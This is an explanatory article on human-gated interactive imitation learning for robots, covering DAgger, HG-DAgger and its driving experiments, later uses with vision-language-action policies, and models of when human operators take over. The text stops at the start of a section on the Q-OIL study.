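# Human-gated interactive imitation learning and the timing of operator takeovers in robots

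## Why robots trained by imitation need corrections on their own mistakes

In human-gated interactive imitation learning, a person watches a robot carry out a task, takes control when its behaviour looks wrong, steers it through the difficult part and then lets it carry on by itself. The recorded corrections go into the training data for the next version of the robot's controller. Researchers have applied the method to cars, robot arms, dexterous hands and humanoids. It exists to address a weakness in the simplest way of teaching a robot by example, and most of the method's design follows from that weakness.

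### Behavioural cloning and covariate shift

The simplest way to train a robot by imitation is behavioural cloning. A person performs the task many times by remote control (teleoperation) while a computer records the robot's sensor readings and the action the person chose at each moment. A supervised learning algorithm then fits a policy, a rule that maps observations to actions. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) write the basic version as finding the policy π that maximises the sum of log π(a | o) over all recorded pairs of an observation o and an action a. The fitted policy should therefore assign high probability to the actions the person took.

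Supervised learning usually assumes that a model's outputs don't affect its future inputs. This assumption fails for a robot, because every movement changes what the camera shows next. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) give the example of a slightly misaligned grasp, which can produce observations unlike any in the demonstrations. Training has not determined what the policy does in that situation. This mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the policy reaches when it acts on its own is called covariate shift.

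In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) trained a small drone by imitation to fly through a forest using one cheap camera. Human pilots steer around trees early, so most of the training examples showed straight flight with trees off to the side. The learned controller was a little worse than the pilots, and it eventually pointed the drone straight at a trunk, closer than any pilot had come. The training data had no examples of the hard turn needed to avoid it.

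Suppose a policy picks a wrong action once in a thousand steps, as long as it stays in situations like those in the demonstrations. If mistakes had no consequences, a task of 100 steps would contain 0.1 mistakes on average and a task of 200 steps would contain 0.2. Now suppose that the first mistake puts the robot somewhere unfamiliar and that every later action is wrong too. The chance that step t is a mistake becomes 1 − 0.999^t. This adds up to about 4.9 mistakes in 100 steps and 18.8 in 200, so a task twice as long has nearly four times the errors. The second assumption is pessimistic, since real robots sometimes return to familiar situations. But *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a worst-case bound of T²ε for a policy with error rate ε over T steps, and points to problems where this quadratic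 growth occurs.

More demonstrations of the same kind do little to fix this problem. In one experiment, a person drove laps of the racing game Super Tux Kart on a track that floats in space, and a linear controller learned to steer from the recordings. Adding laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and the controller did not learn from them how to get back from the edge.

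Models much larger than the linear controller, which worked from a thumbnail-sized image, have a version of the same trouble. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *RaC* that with over 5,000 human demonstrations, the best task-specific models got a single t-shirt onto a hanger only about 75% of the time. They argue that the data is at fault, because demonstrators mostly record clean successes. They found recovery behaviour in only 3.68% of the episodes in DROID, a robot dataset.

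### The DAgger procedure

If the trouble is that the expert never visits the policy's mistakes, the obvious remedy is to collect the expert's answers in the places where the policy goes. Ross and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. "Expert" here means whoever or whatever supplies the right action, a person or a program. The procedure runs as follows:

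1. Record the expert doing the task, and fit a first policy to the recordings.
2. Run that policy and log every state it reaches, including the bad ones.
3. For each of those states, get the action the expert would have taken there.
4. Add these new pairs of state and action to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on the whole pool.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new policy. After the last round, keep whichever policy did best in validation.

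Because step 4 pools the data, the training set gradually fills with the situations that this family of policies tends to get into. It also keeps the original demonstrations, so the policy still learns the ordinary course of the task while it trains on recoveries.

Early policies can be so poor that their rollouts (complete runs of the task) are mostly useless. DAgger therefore has an optional mixing parameter, β, between 0 and 1. At each time step, the robot executes the expert's action with probability β and the policy's action with probability 1 − β. The expert labels the state in either case. When β is 1, the expert chooses every action the robot executes, so the method is equivalent to behavioural cloning. β usually starts at 1 and either shrinks each round, for example to 0.5 and then 0.25, or drops straight to 0 after the first round, which leaves the policy in full control.

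On the floating track, with one lap of new data per round, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off after 15 rounds. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the halving schedule did slightly better than the abrupt one, with an average distance of 3,030 against 2,980 on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long. This is probably because an occasional expert move freed Mario when he got stuck. With the policy alone in charge, he spent much of the early rounds stuck against the same obstacle, generating the same useless data. DAgger also has a proof that, under certain conditions, errors grow in proportion to the length of the task instead of its square.

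The expert in the Mario experiment was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. Programs make excellent DAgger experts. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) used a larger language model to label every turn of a smaller model's attempts to repair software. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, beat the strongest competing training method by 3.6 percentage points on a standard benchmark. Unlike a person, a program gives the same label whether or not anything executes it, and it does not need to feel the controls.

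### Why people find DAgger labelling hard

While the policy flew the forest drone, the pilot held a joystick, and the system recorded the pilot's commands without executing them. Ross and colleagues found that pilots could easily choose left or right but struggled to judge how far to turn without seeing the drone respond. They tended to turn too much, and the next policy risked copying the excess. The team therefore added a line to the video image that slid sideways with the joystick and showed roughly where the command would have taken the drone. The labels also lagged, because pilots had to react to whatever the policy did, without knowing what came next as they would when flying themselves. So the team also let pilots label afterwards, from video slowed to a third of its speed.

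The third difficulty was that DAgger needs labels for every situation the policy gets into, which for a drone includes flying into trees. The team let the pilot take over or force an emergency landing. The override was a safety measure in that experiment, but human-gated methods later made it the main source of data.

Raising β above zero gives a person some control, but only at random moments. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that when a person's input moves the vehicle at one moment and does nothing at the next, the controls seem to lag. People adapt to this and may overcorrect, much as aircraft pilots can cause oscillations by chasing their own corrections. The labels then show how someone handles unfamiliar controls instead of how they normally drive. A larger β reduces this problem but brings training closer to behavioural cloning, with its compounding errors.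 Kelly and colleagues doubt that one can pick a good value in advance, or that a satisfactory value always exists.

The most direct early measurement of how people perform as teachers comes from Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*. In human-centric sampling, their term for ordinary demonstration, the person controls the robot and so determines which states enter the data. In robot-centric sampling, as in DAgger, the policy controls the robot and the person labels what it should have done. Ten Berkeley students, familiar with robotics but not with these algorithms, taught an arm to push one object clear of a cluster of four. Each student gave 20 teleoperated demonstrations, then 40 more, and separately labelled 40 rollouts of the learned policy by watching half-speed video and indicating the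 correct motion with a mouse. After 60 trajectories, including the initial 20, the policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with about 40% for those trained with labelled rollouts.

One reason is that labels given through the labelling interface were a poor record of what the same person would do with a controller in hand. In a follow-up, five of the students teleoperated the arm, then tried to reproduce their own commands through the interface. The correlation between the two was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for translation. The other reason is that the policy's mistakes left the arm in awkward positions, where the right response was to back up or change direction sharply, and those responses were harder to learn.

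In 100 simulated grid worlds, Laskey and colleagues also found that robot-centric sampling did clearly better when the policy was a simple linear model, but that this advantage disappeared when the policy was a deep decision tree with enough data. They suggested more broadly that expressive models might learn perfectly well from demonstrations. That suggestion has held up less well, as the shirt-hanging plateau indicates. In *Hand-in-the-Loop*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) retrained a large pretrained policy for a pair of dexterous hands, once on its own rollouts with live human corrections and once on an equal duration of extra teleoperation. The policy retrained with corrections performed 19% better on average over three long tasks.

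The two results are more compatible than they first appear, because the Berkeley students labelled after the fact and never felt the effect of a label. An operator who takes over a running robot starts from a state the policy reached, so the data cover the policy's mistakes. The operator then drives with normal feedback, so the actions are ones they would take in practice. The 2016 study did not test this combination.

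### Who holds the gate

When both a person and a policy can control the robot, the gate is whatever decides at each moment whose command reaches the motors. In DAgger, the gate is the coin toss. In a human-gated scheme, it is the operator, the person supervising the robot. The operator chooses when to take control (the takeover), keeps it without interruption for as long as they like (the intervention) and chooses when to give it back (the handback). *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot-gated scheme as one in which the robot calls for the expert when it is unsure of the best action or in a risky state. For instance, *Reward-DAgger* (2026) uses a model that estimates progress on the task from camera images, and one of the failure signs it targets is a sudden loss of progress.

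Human gating requires one attentive operator per robot. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) gives this as the reason for using an automatic trigger, based on the gap between predicted and measured contact forces, so that one expert can supervise several robots. However, someone then has to build a trigger that fires on the failures that matter.

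Some systems don't fit entirely into one category. *VR-DAgger* (2026) offers live override and also selects segments of past rollouts for the person to label. Smith and colleagues propose a scheme in which the person decides when to step in, but the robot then executes a blend of the person's commands and its own.

### The policies in recent experiments

Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA is built on a large network pretrained on images and text. This network processes camera views and a written instruction, and another component turns the result into robot actions. Pretraining helps VLAs recognise objects and follow instructions, but it does not eliminate covariate shift. Li and colleagues describe VLAs controlling dexterous hands as prone to compounding errors.

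Most of these policies also predict actions in chunks. From each observation, the policy predicts the next H actions, and the robot executes the first K before the policy processes a new observation. Smith and colleagues use H = 16 and K = 8. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026) use H = 32 and K = 25 in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*. According to Lazzati and colleagues, nearly all state-of-the-art robot policies now use some form of chunking.

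*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that sufficiently long action chunks keep compounding error limited if the physical system is stable in a particular sense. Lazzati and colleagues agree that chunking reduces this error, but in many of their tests a policy that predicted a single action from a slightly old observation did just as well, so the chunk itself may not be what causes the reduction.

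The robot acts on stale information for K steps at a time, and an operator's takeover can land in the middle of a chunk, which complicates the training data. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which runs human-gated correction on several robots at once, trains only on chunks in which the human supplied every action. It also discards the first few candidate chunks after each takeover to reduce the influence of hesitation and abrupt movements during the handover.

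### The correction loop

Corrections usually supplement behavioural cloning rather than replace it. Zhu and colleagues begin with 200 demonstrations per task and add human corrections only where the cloned policy still fails systematically. Their finished policies succeeded in all 20 trials on each of five tasks, but they also used reinforcement learning where failures remained after the corrections, so the results are not due to corrections alone. Corrections do not always improve a policy. *ROVE* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, found that HG-DAgger, the standard human-gated algorithm, performed worse than the policy trained on demonstrations alone on both of its tasks, and that the retrained robot often hesitated. It attributes this to intervention data not being good enough to imitate directly. The quality of the data depends heavily on when the operator steps in and what happens next.

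The loop is simple, and *Learning to Fold* (2026), by an entrant in a 2026 garment-folding competition, describes it in one sentence. The operator watches the robot fold on its own. When it starts to fail, the operator takes over by teleoperation, corrects the fold and hands control back so the robot can continue. After a batch of these rollouts, a new policy is trained on the earlier data plus the corrections, and the operator watches again for a different set of mistakes.

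## The HG-DAgger algorithm and its driving experiments

HG-DAgger (Human-Gated DAgger) gave the correction loop its standard form. Kelly and colleagues released it in 2018 and presented it at a robotics conference in 2019. They designed it to teach cars to drive, assuming that people give better examples when they have uninterrupted stretches of control. The algorithm produces both a policy and a threshold for judging where that policy is likely to fail.

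### The gate and the dataset

In HG-DAgger, the operator drives whenever the car is in an unsafe state, and the policy drives the rest of the time. Kelly and colleagues call the states that the operator judges safe the permitted set, P. The gate is a function g of the car's state x:

g(x) = 1 if x is outside P, and g(x) = 0 if x is inside P

The command that reaches the car during a rollout is then

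π(x) = g(x) · π_H(x) + (1 − g(x)) · π_N(o)

Here π_H is the human operator's choice of action and π_N is the policy's (N stands for "novice"). Since g is either 0 or 1, one of the two terms is always zero, so the car executes either the operator's command or the policy's.

The operator's action depends on the full state x, while the policy's action depends only on an observation o, which is whatever part of the state the policy receives as input. People have many sources of information that the policy lacks. The data from one round of training are

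D_i = all pairs (o, π_H(x)) from the round's rollouts for which g(x) = 1

Each pair combines the policy's observation with the operator's action, so the policy must learn to reproduce decisions that the operator may have based on information the policy doesn't receive. HG-DAgger adds no data from steps under the policy's control, whereas in DAgger the expert labels every state. Kelly and colleagues start the dataset with demonstrations of normal driving and expect the corrections to teach the policy how to return to it.

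The equations simplify what an operator does. P exists only in the operator's judgement. The gate also depends only on the current state, so the same driver is always in control in a given state. In practice, people need time to notice a problem and turn the wheel, and they may keep control for a while after the car is safe again.

### The algorithm step by step

The inputs are a human operator, a set of demonstrations and a first policy cloned from them. The full procedure is short:

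1. Put the demonstrations in the dataset D, and open an empty log I.
2. Run the current policy for a fixed number of rollouts while the operator watches.
3. At every time step, check who has control. If the operator has it, record the observation and the operator's action. If the policy has it, record nothing.
4. If the operator is taking control at this very step, write the policy's current "doubt" in the log. Doubt is a measure of the policy's uncertainty.
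5. After the last rollout of the round, add the new pairs to D and train the next policy on all of D.
6. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds. Then compute a threshold τ from the log, and return it with the final policy.

The demonstrations in step 1 matter because the policy determines which states the rollouts visit. An untrained policy would lead them to states that no trained policy visits, so the operator's corrections there would be of little use later.

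### How the takeovers set a risk threshold

The policy in HG-DAgger is an ensemble of neural networks that learn the same task and each propose an action. The networks should agree where training data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce. Each output (here steering angle and speed) has a variance across the networks, and doubt is the Euclidean norm of these variances. If the variance is 0.03 for steering angle and 0.04 for speed, the doubt is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05.

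Kelly and colleagues expect states with high doubt to be risky for two reasons. The policy has had few examples to learn from in those states, and the states themselves are more likely to be dangerous, since experienced drivers avoid dangerous situations and so provide little data from them.

An earlier algorithm, EnsembleDAgger, let the policy act only while its doubt stayed below a threshold, but included no method for choosing that threshold. HG-DAgger calculates the threshold, τ, from the operator's takeovers. Each takeover adds one doubt value to the log, and τ is the mean of the last quarter of the entries. With 40 takeovers, for example, τ would be the average doubt at the last ten.

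The log covers several policies, from the first cloned one to the nearly finished one. Takeovers from late rounds are the most relevant because they interrupted policies close to the final one, but an average over very few takeovers would be unreliable. Kelly and colleagues chose the last quarter as a compromise.

During training, the operator alone decides who drives, so the threshold is used only afterwards. It defines an estimated permitted set, P̂, containing every state in which the final policy's doubt is at most τ. Kelly and colleagues suggest that a future system could switch to a more cautious controller whenever doubt rises above τ.

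P̂ only roughly approximates the operator's judgement. Because τ is an average, some of the takeovers used to compute it will usually have happened at doubt levels below τ, in states that P̂ counts as permitted. The networks can also agree on a wrong action, so that doubt is low even though the operator has to step in.

### Results in simulation

The test task was to drive along a one-way road with two 3-metre lanes, weaving between stationary cars. These obstacles were spaced 30 metres apart, give or take 5, each in a randomly chosen lane. The policy's input was seven numbers rather than camera images: the car's position across the road, heading and speed, the distances to the two edges of its lane, and the distances to the next obstacle in each lane.

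Kelly and colleagues compared behavioural cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger. All three methods started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 human actions, and then trained for five rounds with 2,000 more labels per round. HG-DAgger's last round had fewer labels because by then the policy avoided most situations that required a takeover. DAgger's β began at 0.85 and was multiplied by 0.85 after each round.

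On eight fixed obstacle layouts, HG-DAgger's collision and road-departure rates fell faster and more steadily than those of the other two methods. DAgger's results became erratic in the later rounds. Kelly and colleagues suspect that, as β fell, perceived lag in the controls degraded the human's labels, but they did not test this separately.

Two features of the design limit the comparison. First, β was still about 0.44 in the fifth round under that schedule, so the human was choosing nearly half of DAgger's executed actions. β fell much more slowly than in the halving schedule that Ross and colleagues used for Super Mario Bros., and a different schedule might have done better or worse. Second, each method gets the same number of labels but not the same amount of the operator's time. HG-DAgger stores nothing while the policy drives, so an operator has to supervise for more than 2,000 time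 steps to produce 2,000 labels.

Kelly and colleagues also tested the threshold by starting the final policy from states inside and outside P̂ and counting its errors. They drew both groups from the same moderate range of conditions, with headings within 15 degrees of straight ahead and speeds of 4 to 5 metres per second, so that the outside group would not consist of states too extreme to recover from.

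| Starting state | Collisions per km | Road departures per km | Mean length of a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside P̂ | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.6 s |
| Outside P̂ | 7.53 | 12.09 | 3.7 s |

When the policy started inside the estimated set, collisions were about 12 times less frequent and road departures about 20 times less frequent. Doubt therefore separated safer starting states from riskier ones, even within a narrow range of conditions.

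Many other thresholds might have produced such a gap, so Kelly and colleagues also checked the value of τ, using a policy trained on a real car. They divided maps of the road into pixels and measured how well the threshold separated free space from occupied space, with occupied space defined as anything off the road or inside an obstacle car. Across 40 random layouts, τ was close to the best possible threshold on every measure they examined. In the layout they illustrate, a slightly higher value classed dangerous areas as safe, and a slightly lower one classed safe areas as dangerous. They acknowledge that free space is an imperfect stand-in for safety, because a car in free space may already be unable to avoid a crash.

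### Results on a real car

For the road tests, the team used a real MG-GS car with lidar and precise positioning, and simulated the obstacles. One person served as safety driver throughout. A second person, who could see the simulated road and obstacles, gave commands through an auxiliary steering wheel and pedals. During HG-DAgger training, this second driver took over by turning the wheel and handed control back by pressing a button.

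Each finished policy drove the same five obstacle layouts:

| Method | Collisions | Road departures | Distance from human steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1 | 6 | 0.117 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 | 0.106 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 | 0.083 |

The last column gives the Bhattacharyya distance, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the steering angles of the policy and those of human drivers. By this measure, HG-DAgger's steering was 21% closer to human steering than DAgger's.

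The real-vehicle tests were small. Judging by the reported rates, the cloned policy and the DAgger policy each drove only about a kilometre, and HG-DAgger had just one fewer collision and one fewer departure than DAgger. Kelly and colleagues warn that the limited data reduces the statistical significance of the results, which they treat mainly as a sign that the method deserves more testing on real vehicles. The simulation results are stronger evidence for the algorithm.

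Kelly and colleagues limit HG-DAgger to tasks in which a person can quickly recognise a dangerous situation and react to it, because the operator is responsible for safety during training.

### Confidence-Based Autonomy, an earlier scheme

The closest predecessor that Kelly and colleagues identify is Confidence-Based Autonomy. Chernova and Veloso (2014) present it in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, first published in a journal in 2009. The method combines a robot gate with human corrections. The learner chooses among a few discrete actions and asks the teacher for help in unfamiliar situations, which are unlike anything in the demonstrations, and in ambiguous ones, where the demonstrations point to different actions.

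The algorithm detects unfamiliar states by their distance from the nearest demonstrated state. If that distance exceeds three times the average distance between neighbouring points in the dataset, the learner stops and asks for help. The algorithm detects ambiguous states by the classifier's confidence. To set the confidence threshold, Chernova and Veloso hold back some of the demonstrations and average the classifier's confidence on the ones it gets wrong. They set a separate threshold for each boundary between actions.

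The teacher can also correct the learner when it is confident but wrong. The algorithm saves the state in which the learner made its last decision and attaches the teacher's correction to that state. For example, if the car has come too close to the one in front, the teacher can indicate that it should have changed lanes earlier. HG-DAgger has no equivalent step. It labels states only while the operator has control, so the states just before a takeover get no labels.

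Chernova and Veloso tested five ways of choosing demonstrations in a simulated highway game. The learner's car travelled at a constant 60 miles per hour among slower traffic and could only stay in its lane or move left or right. All five methods started from the same 300 demonstrations.

| Who chose the demonstrations | Total demonstrations | Time in collision at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, guessing in advance what would help | 1,300 | 2.7% |
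| Learner, one fixed confidence threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Learner, a threshold for each boundary | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher, only correcting mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| Learner's requests plus teacher's corrections | 703 | 0% |

Only the two methods with corrections eliminated collisions. Without corrections, the remaining errors were mostly lane changes that clipped another car's bumper. The learner was confident when it made these errors, so it did not request a demonstration. In the combined method, the learner's requests produced 83% of all demonstrations, but the teacher's corrections made up 73% of the last 100.

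Corrections alone were more efficient than the combined method, but the learner had to make mistakes before the teacher could correct them. It collided 278 times during training, compared with 188 when it could also ask for help. Corrections alone also required the teacher's constant attention, and the simulation had to run at 2 frames per second instead of 5 so that the teacher could label mistakes accurately. The only teacher was one of the two researchers, so the experiment does not show how well other people would teach the learner.

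Kelly and colleagues object that requests from the learner switch control back and forth, much as DAgger's coin toss does. This mattered little in the highway game, which paused for every request, but a car in traffic cannot pause. They also prefer neural networks to the simpler statistical models that Chernova and Veloso used, and they call the rule of three times the average distance ad hoc. That criticism is fair for the distance rule, but it overlooks the confidence thresholds, which Confidence-Based Autonomy learns from data. Each threshold is an average score over the classifier's errors, much as τ is an average score over the operator's takeovers.

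### Use at scale in BC-Z

The driving experiments involved one task and a policy with seven inputs. In *BC-Z*, Jang, Irpan and colleagues (2022) used the same scheme to teach robot arms 100 tasks from camera images, such as placing a bottle in a bowl or wiping a tray. Seven operators worked with 12 robots. They first recorded 11,108 complete demonstrations, then 14,769 episodes in which the current policy attempted the task under supervision. The team deployed 16 successive policies during this second phase.

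The operator stood behind the robot with two virtual-reality controllers, holding down a button to override the policy and releasing it to return control. Jang and colleagues chose this arrangement because ordinary DAgger labelling is hard with robot arms.

To separate the value of the corrections from the effect of extra data, they also trained two policies on the same number of episodes. One learned only from full demonstrations, while half of the other's episodes were collected with HG-DAgger. The demonstration-only policy succeeded 27% of the time at placing a bottle in a ceramic bowl, and the mixed-data policy succeeded 53% of the time. Across eight tasks, their success rates were 23% and 47%.

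Corrections did not make up for a shortage of data, though. On four other tasks, single-task policies trained on just over 300 demonstrations, including corrections, never succeeded. Jang and colleagues attributed this to the wide variety of objects, positions and clutter that each policy had to handle.

The number of takeovers per episode also gave the team a running estimate of each policy's quality without separate tests. Policies that needed fewer takeovers had higher success rates, partly because an episode counted as a success for the policy only if nobody intervened. The measure still saves robot time, because the same rollouts provide training data and a measure of progress.

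### HG-DAgger with current robot policies

*Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (Yan, Gongye and colleagues, 2026) describes existing human-in-the-loop methods as following the HG-DAgger paradigm, which common robot-learning software now includes. Hugging Face's *Policy Deployment (lerobot-rollout)* documents a human-gated mode called "dagger" in LeRobot, an open-source robotics library. The operator pauses the policy with the space bar and starts or ends a correction with the tab key, or uses a foot pedal. By default, the software records only the corrections and saves each one as its own episode. Users can also choose to record the frames in which the policy controls the robot, with a tag marking which frames came from the human.

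*Using HG-DAgger with Franka*, a guide from the robot-policy training framework RLinf, gives a recipe for VLAs on a Franka arm. The user collects demonstrations by teleoperation, fine-tunes the VLA on them, and then runs it under supervision, with an option to save only the expert's steps. The configuration file also has a β that starts at 1.0 and decays by a factor of 0.99. RLinf's *DAgger for Embodied Policies* describes the same kind of β schedule for ordinary DAgger, where an expert relabels the rollouts.

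*Meituan-Robotics-0* (Meituan Robotics Team, 2026), which presents a VLA for tabletop tasks, gives a more detailed recipe. Operators take over when the robot stalls, makes an error or becomes unsafe. The team keeps only the human-controlled steps from successful episodes. After each round, it retrains from the same pretrained checkpoint on all the demonstrations and corrections collected so far, weighting every sample equally.

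This policy predicts 50 actions at a time, and each training sample must be 50 consecutive actions from a single stretch of human control, so shorter corrections add no training data. The original algorithm could learn from an intervention of a single time step because its policy predicted one action at a time.

The team applied the recipe to its own model and to π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. After fine-tuning on 400 demonstrations of garment folding, neither model finished a fold within the two-minute limit in 30 trials. Adding 400 episodes with corrections substantially improved both. Because this comparison doubles the number of episodes, it is weaker evidence that corrections themselves help than the equal-sized comparison in BC-Z. The gains levelled off after the first few rounds of corrections on folding and on a letter-block task, but continued on plugging in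 an Ethernet cable. On the cable task, a variant that also learned from the policy's replaced actions as negative examples reached 70% success and beat HG-DAgger after every round.

HG-DAgger has also become a standard baseline for other ways of improving VLAs, and its results in these comparisons are mixed. In *EXPO-FT*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on eight tasks and tested each policy 30 times per task.

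| Task | Demonstrations only | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a flower in a bottle | 14 | 24 |
| Scooping candy | 22 | 28 |
| Picking up a cube | 22 | 26 |
| Hanging a second light bulb | 21 | 25 |
| Flipping an egg | 16 | 18 |
| Plugging in the lights | 23 | 24 |
| Hanging a first light bulb | 23 | 18 |
| Pool shot | 23 | 14 |
| Average | 20.5 | 22.1 |

With 30 trials, chance could easily explain the drop of five successes on the first light bulb. The drop of nine on the pool shot is harder to attribute to chance, and it resembles the humanoid results in *ROVE*, where HG-DAgger also did worse than demonstrations alone. EXPO-FT succeeded in all 30 trials on every task. It also uses human takeovers, but combines them with reinforcement learning, in which the policy improves by trial and error using a signal of success or failure. Dong and colleagues point out that HG-DAgger only imitates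 the human's corrections. It has no measure of success to optimise and cannot learn from the policy's own imperfect attempts.

None of these current recipes uses a doubt threshold τ. Dropping it does not change the policy, since τ never affected training, and it avoids the need for an ensemble, which would multiply the compute needed to train models with billions of parameters. But τ gave an estimate of which situations the finished policy could not handle. The number of takeovers per episode, which BC-Z used as its running measure, shows how often a policy gets into trouble but does not predict when it will.

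The reasons for taking over have broadened too. Kelly and colleagues asked their driver to watch for danger. The operators in BC-Z also stepped in when they believed the policy would not complete the task, and Meituan's operators step in when the robot stalls. A driver can see that a car is leaving its lane, but an operator has to predict whether a slow or awkward grasp will eventually succeed, and two operators watching the same robot may disagree.

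## How operators decide when to take over

HG-DAgger represents the operator's judgement as a function g but does not specify how the operator decides when to take over. Researchers have two practical reasons to model that decision. First, experiments with real operators are slow, so many studies use simulated ones, and an algorithm can appear to work well simply because the simulated operator takes over at convenient moments. Second, some algorithms learn from the timing of takeovers, which requires an assumption about what prompts a takeover.

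### A fixed safe region

The model closest to HG-DAgger's permitted set comes from McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*. They assume that a supervisor imagines how the robot could still steer, and steps in when a collision is becoming hard to avoid. A function V_S(x) measures how much clearance the robot would keep from obstacles if, starting from state x, it steered away as well as the supervisor believes it can. The supervisor takes over when

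V_S(x) ≤ μ + w

Here μ is the supervisor's safety margin, and w is random noise with mean 0 and variance σ², which represents misperception and uneven reaction times. V_S depends on the supervisor's beliefs, which may be wrong, so a supervisor who underestimates how sharply the robot can turn will step in when it is in no danger.

To fit the model to one person, McPherson and colleagues record the states in which that person takes over. They then try several assumptions about how sharply the person thinks the robot can turn, and keep the one for which V_S varies least across the takeover states. They estimate μ as the average of V_S over those states.

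They tested the model on 12 people, who first drove a simulated car for a minute and then watched cars approach obstacles. Of 440 takeovers, 397 came while the car could still have avoided the obstacle by itself. The participants then supervised teams of simulated robots that each had a 20% chance of overlooking an obstacle. When the robots swerved at the last safe moment, people removed an average of 12.5 obstacles per trial that the robots had already detected. The average fell to 7.3 when the robots swerved at the boundary estimated from the person's own earlier takeovers. This was 58% of the original number, compared with the 55% the model had predicted.

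A third team, which kept far away from every obstacle, had only 4.7 needless removals, so reducing them did not require a personal model. The safe-region idea is also hard to apply when failure isn't a collision. For example, a robot arm that hovers indefinitely above a cup is safe, but an operator will still want to take over.

### A threshold on the current action

Simulated operators often judge the robot's actions instead of its position. Reinforcement learning supplies a convenient measure for this, the action value Q(s, a), which is the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, use the following rule:

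P(takeover in s) = β if Q(s, a_exp) > Q(s, a_robot) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise

The operator takes over with probability β if the action they would take, a_exp, has a value more than δ above that of the robot's action, a_robot. Otherwise, the probability is 1 − β. Here δ is the operator's tolerance, and Luo and colleagues set β close to 1, for example at 0.95. Suppose δ is 0.1 and the operator's action has a value of 0.8. The chance of a takeover is then 5% if the robot's action has a value of 0.75, and 95% if it has a value of 0.6.

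Under this rule, an operator can use an accurate Q to judge when the robot is doing badly and still be clumsy at the controls, because people often recognise mistakes they cannot correct well. RLIF relies on this, since it learns mainly from the fact that a takeover happened.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may not fully represent real people, and they also tested RLIF with a human operator on a real arm. The simulated operator is unrealistic partly because it reacts to a single poor action and ignores everything before it. With β at 0.95, it also interrupts a flawless robot about once every 20 steps.

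*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) adds a simple form of memory to its simulated operator, who takes over when the robot's accumulated error passes a threshold. One large error or a run of small ones can trigger a takeover, and a higher threshold delays it.

### MILE and the operator's expectations

Operators usually cannot inspect an action before the robot executes it, so *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) models takeovers as a response to what the operator expects the robot to do. In the paper's example, a robot moves quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. A person is likely to intervene because they expect the jar to fall and break. If the jar is plastic, they still expect it to fall, but they are less likely to take over because the fall would do less harm.

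The formula uses a probit model, a standard tool for describing yes-or-no choices:

P(takeover in s) = Σ_a π_h(a | s) · Φ(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c)

The term π_h(a | s) is the probability that the operator, if in control, would choose action a. E[Q(s, a′)] is the average of Q over the actions a′ that the operator expects from the robot. The constant c is the effort of stepping in, and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the result into a probability. If c is 1 and the operator's action is better than the expected robot action by 2, the probability is Φ(1), or about 84%. It is 50% if the advantage is 1, and about 16% if there is no advantage.

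Robots rarely come with a known Q. Korkmaz and Bıyık get around this by assuming that the operator chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q). A difference between two Q values then equals a difference between two log-probabilities:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) = ln π_h(a | s) − ln π_h(a′ | s)

MILE can therefore train two neural networks directly on recorded sessions. One models what the operator expects the robot to do, and the other models the operator's own choices and becomes the robot's new policy. Training fits both networks to when the operator took over and when they did not. On a real robot arm, MILE reached 80% success at fitting an octagonal block through a matching hole after four rounds of three rollouts each.

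Korkmaz and Bıyık also tested the model's predictions with 10 participants, who intervened about 30 to 40% of the time on the same task. MILE predicted their interventions better than both a neural network trained to classify them and a rule that always predicted no intervention.

The researchers set the constant c by hand for each task, at values from 3 to 150, rather than by measuring anyone's effort. In simulation, they tuned it to keep the operator in control less than 30% of the time. The model also assumes that operators can accurately predict what the robot will do, which is doubtful when they first encounter a new policy. Korkmaz and Bıyık add that the model leaves out people who notice a problem but wait to see whether the robot recovers.

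### Stalled progress in the Q-OIL study

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar et al., 2026) tested these assumptions by recording eight people familiar with teleoperation as each supervised a simulated robot arm on three manipulation tasks. The 24 runs produced about 2,000 rollouts and 200,000 transitions (single time steps). The arm learned by reinforcement learning during the sessions, so participants saw both poor and fairly competent behaviour. They watched two camera views and took over with a SpaceMouse, a controller that moves the arm in three dimensions.

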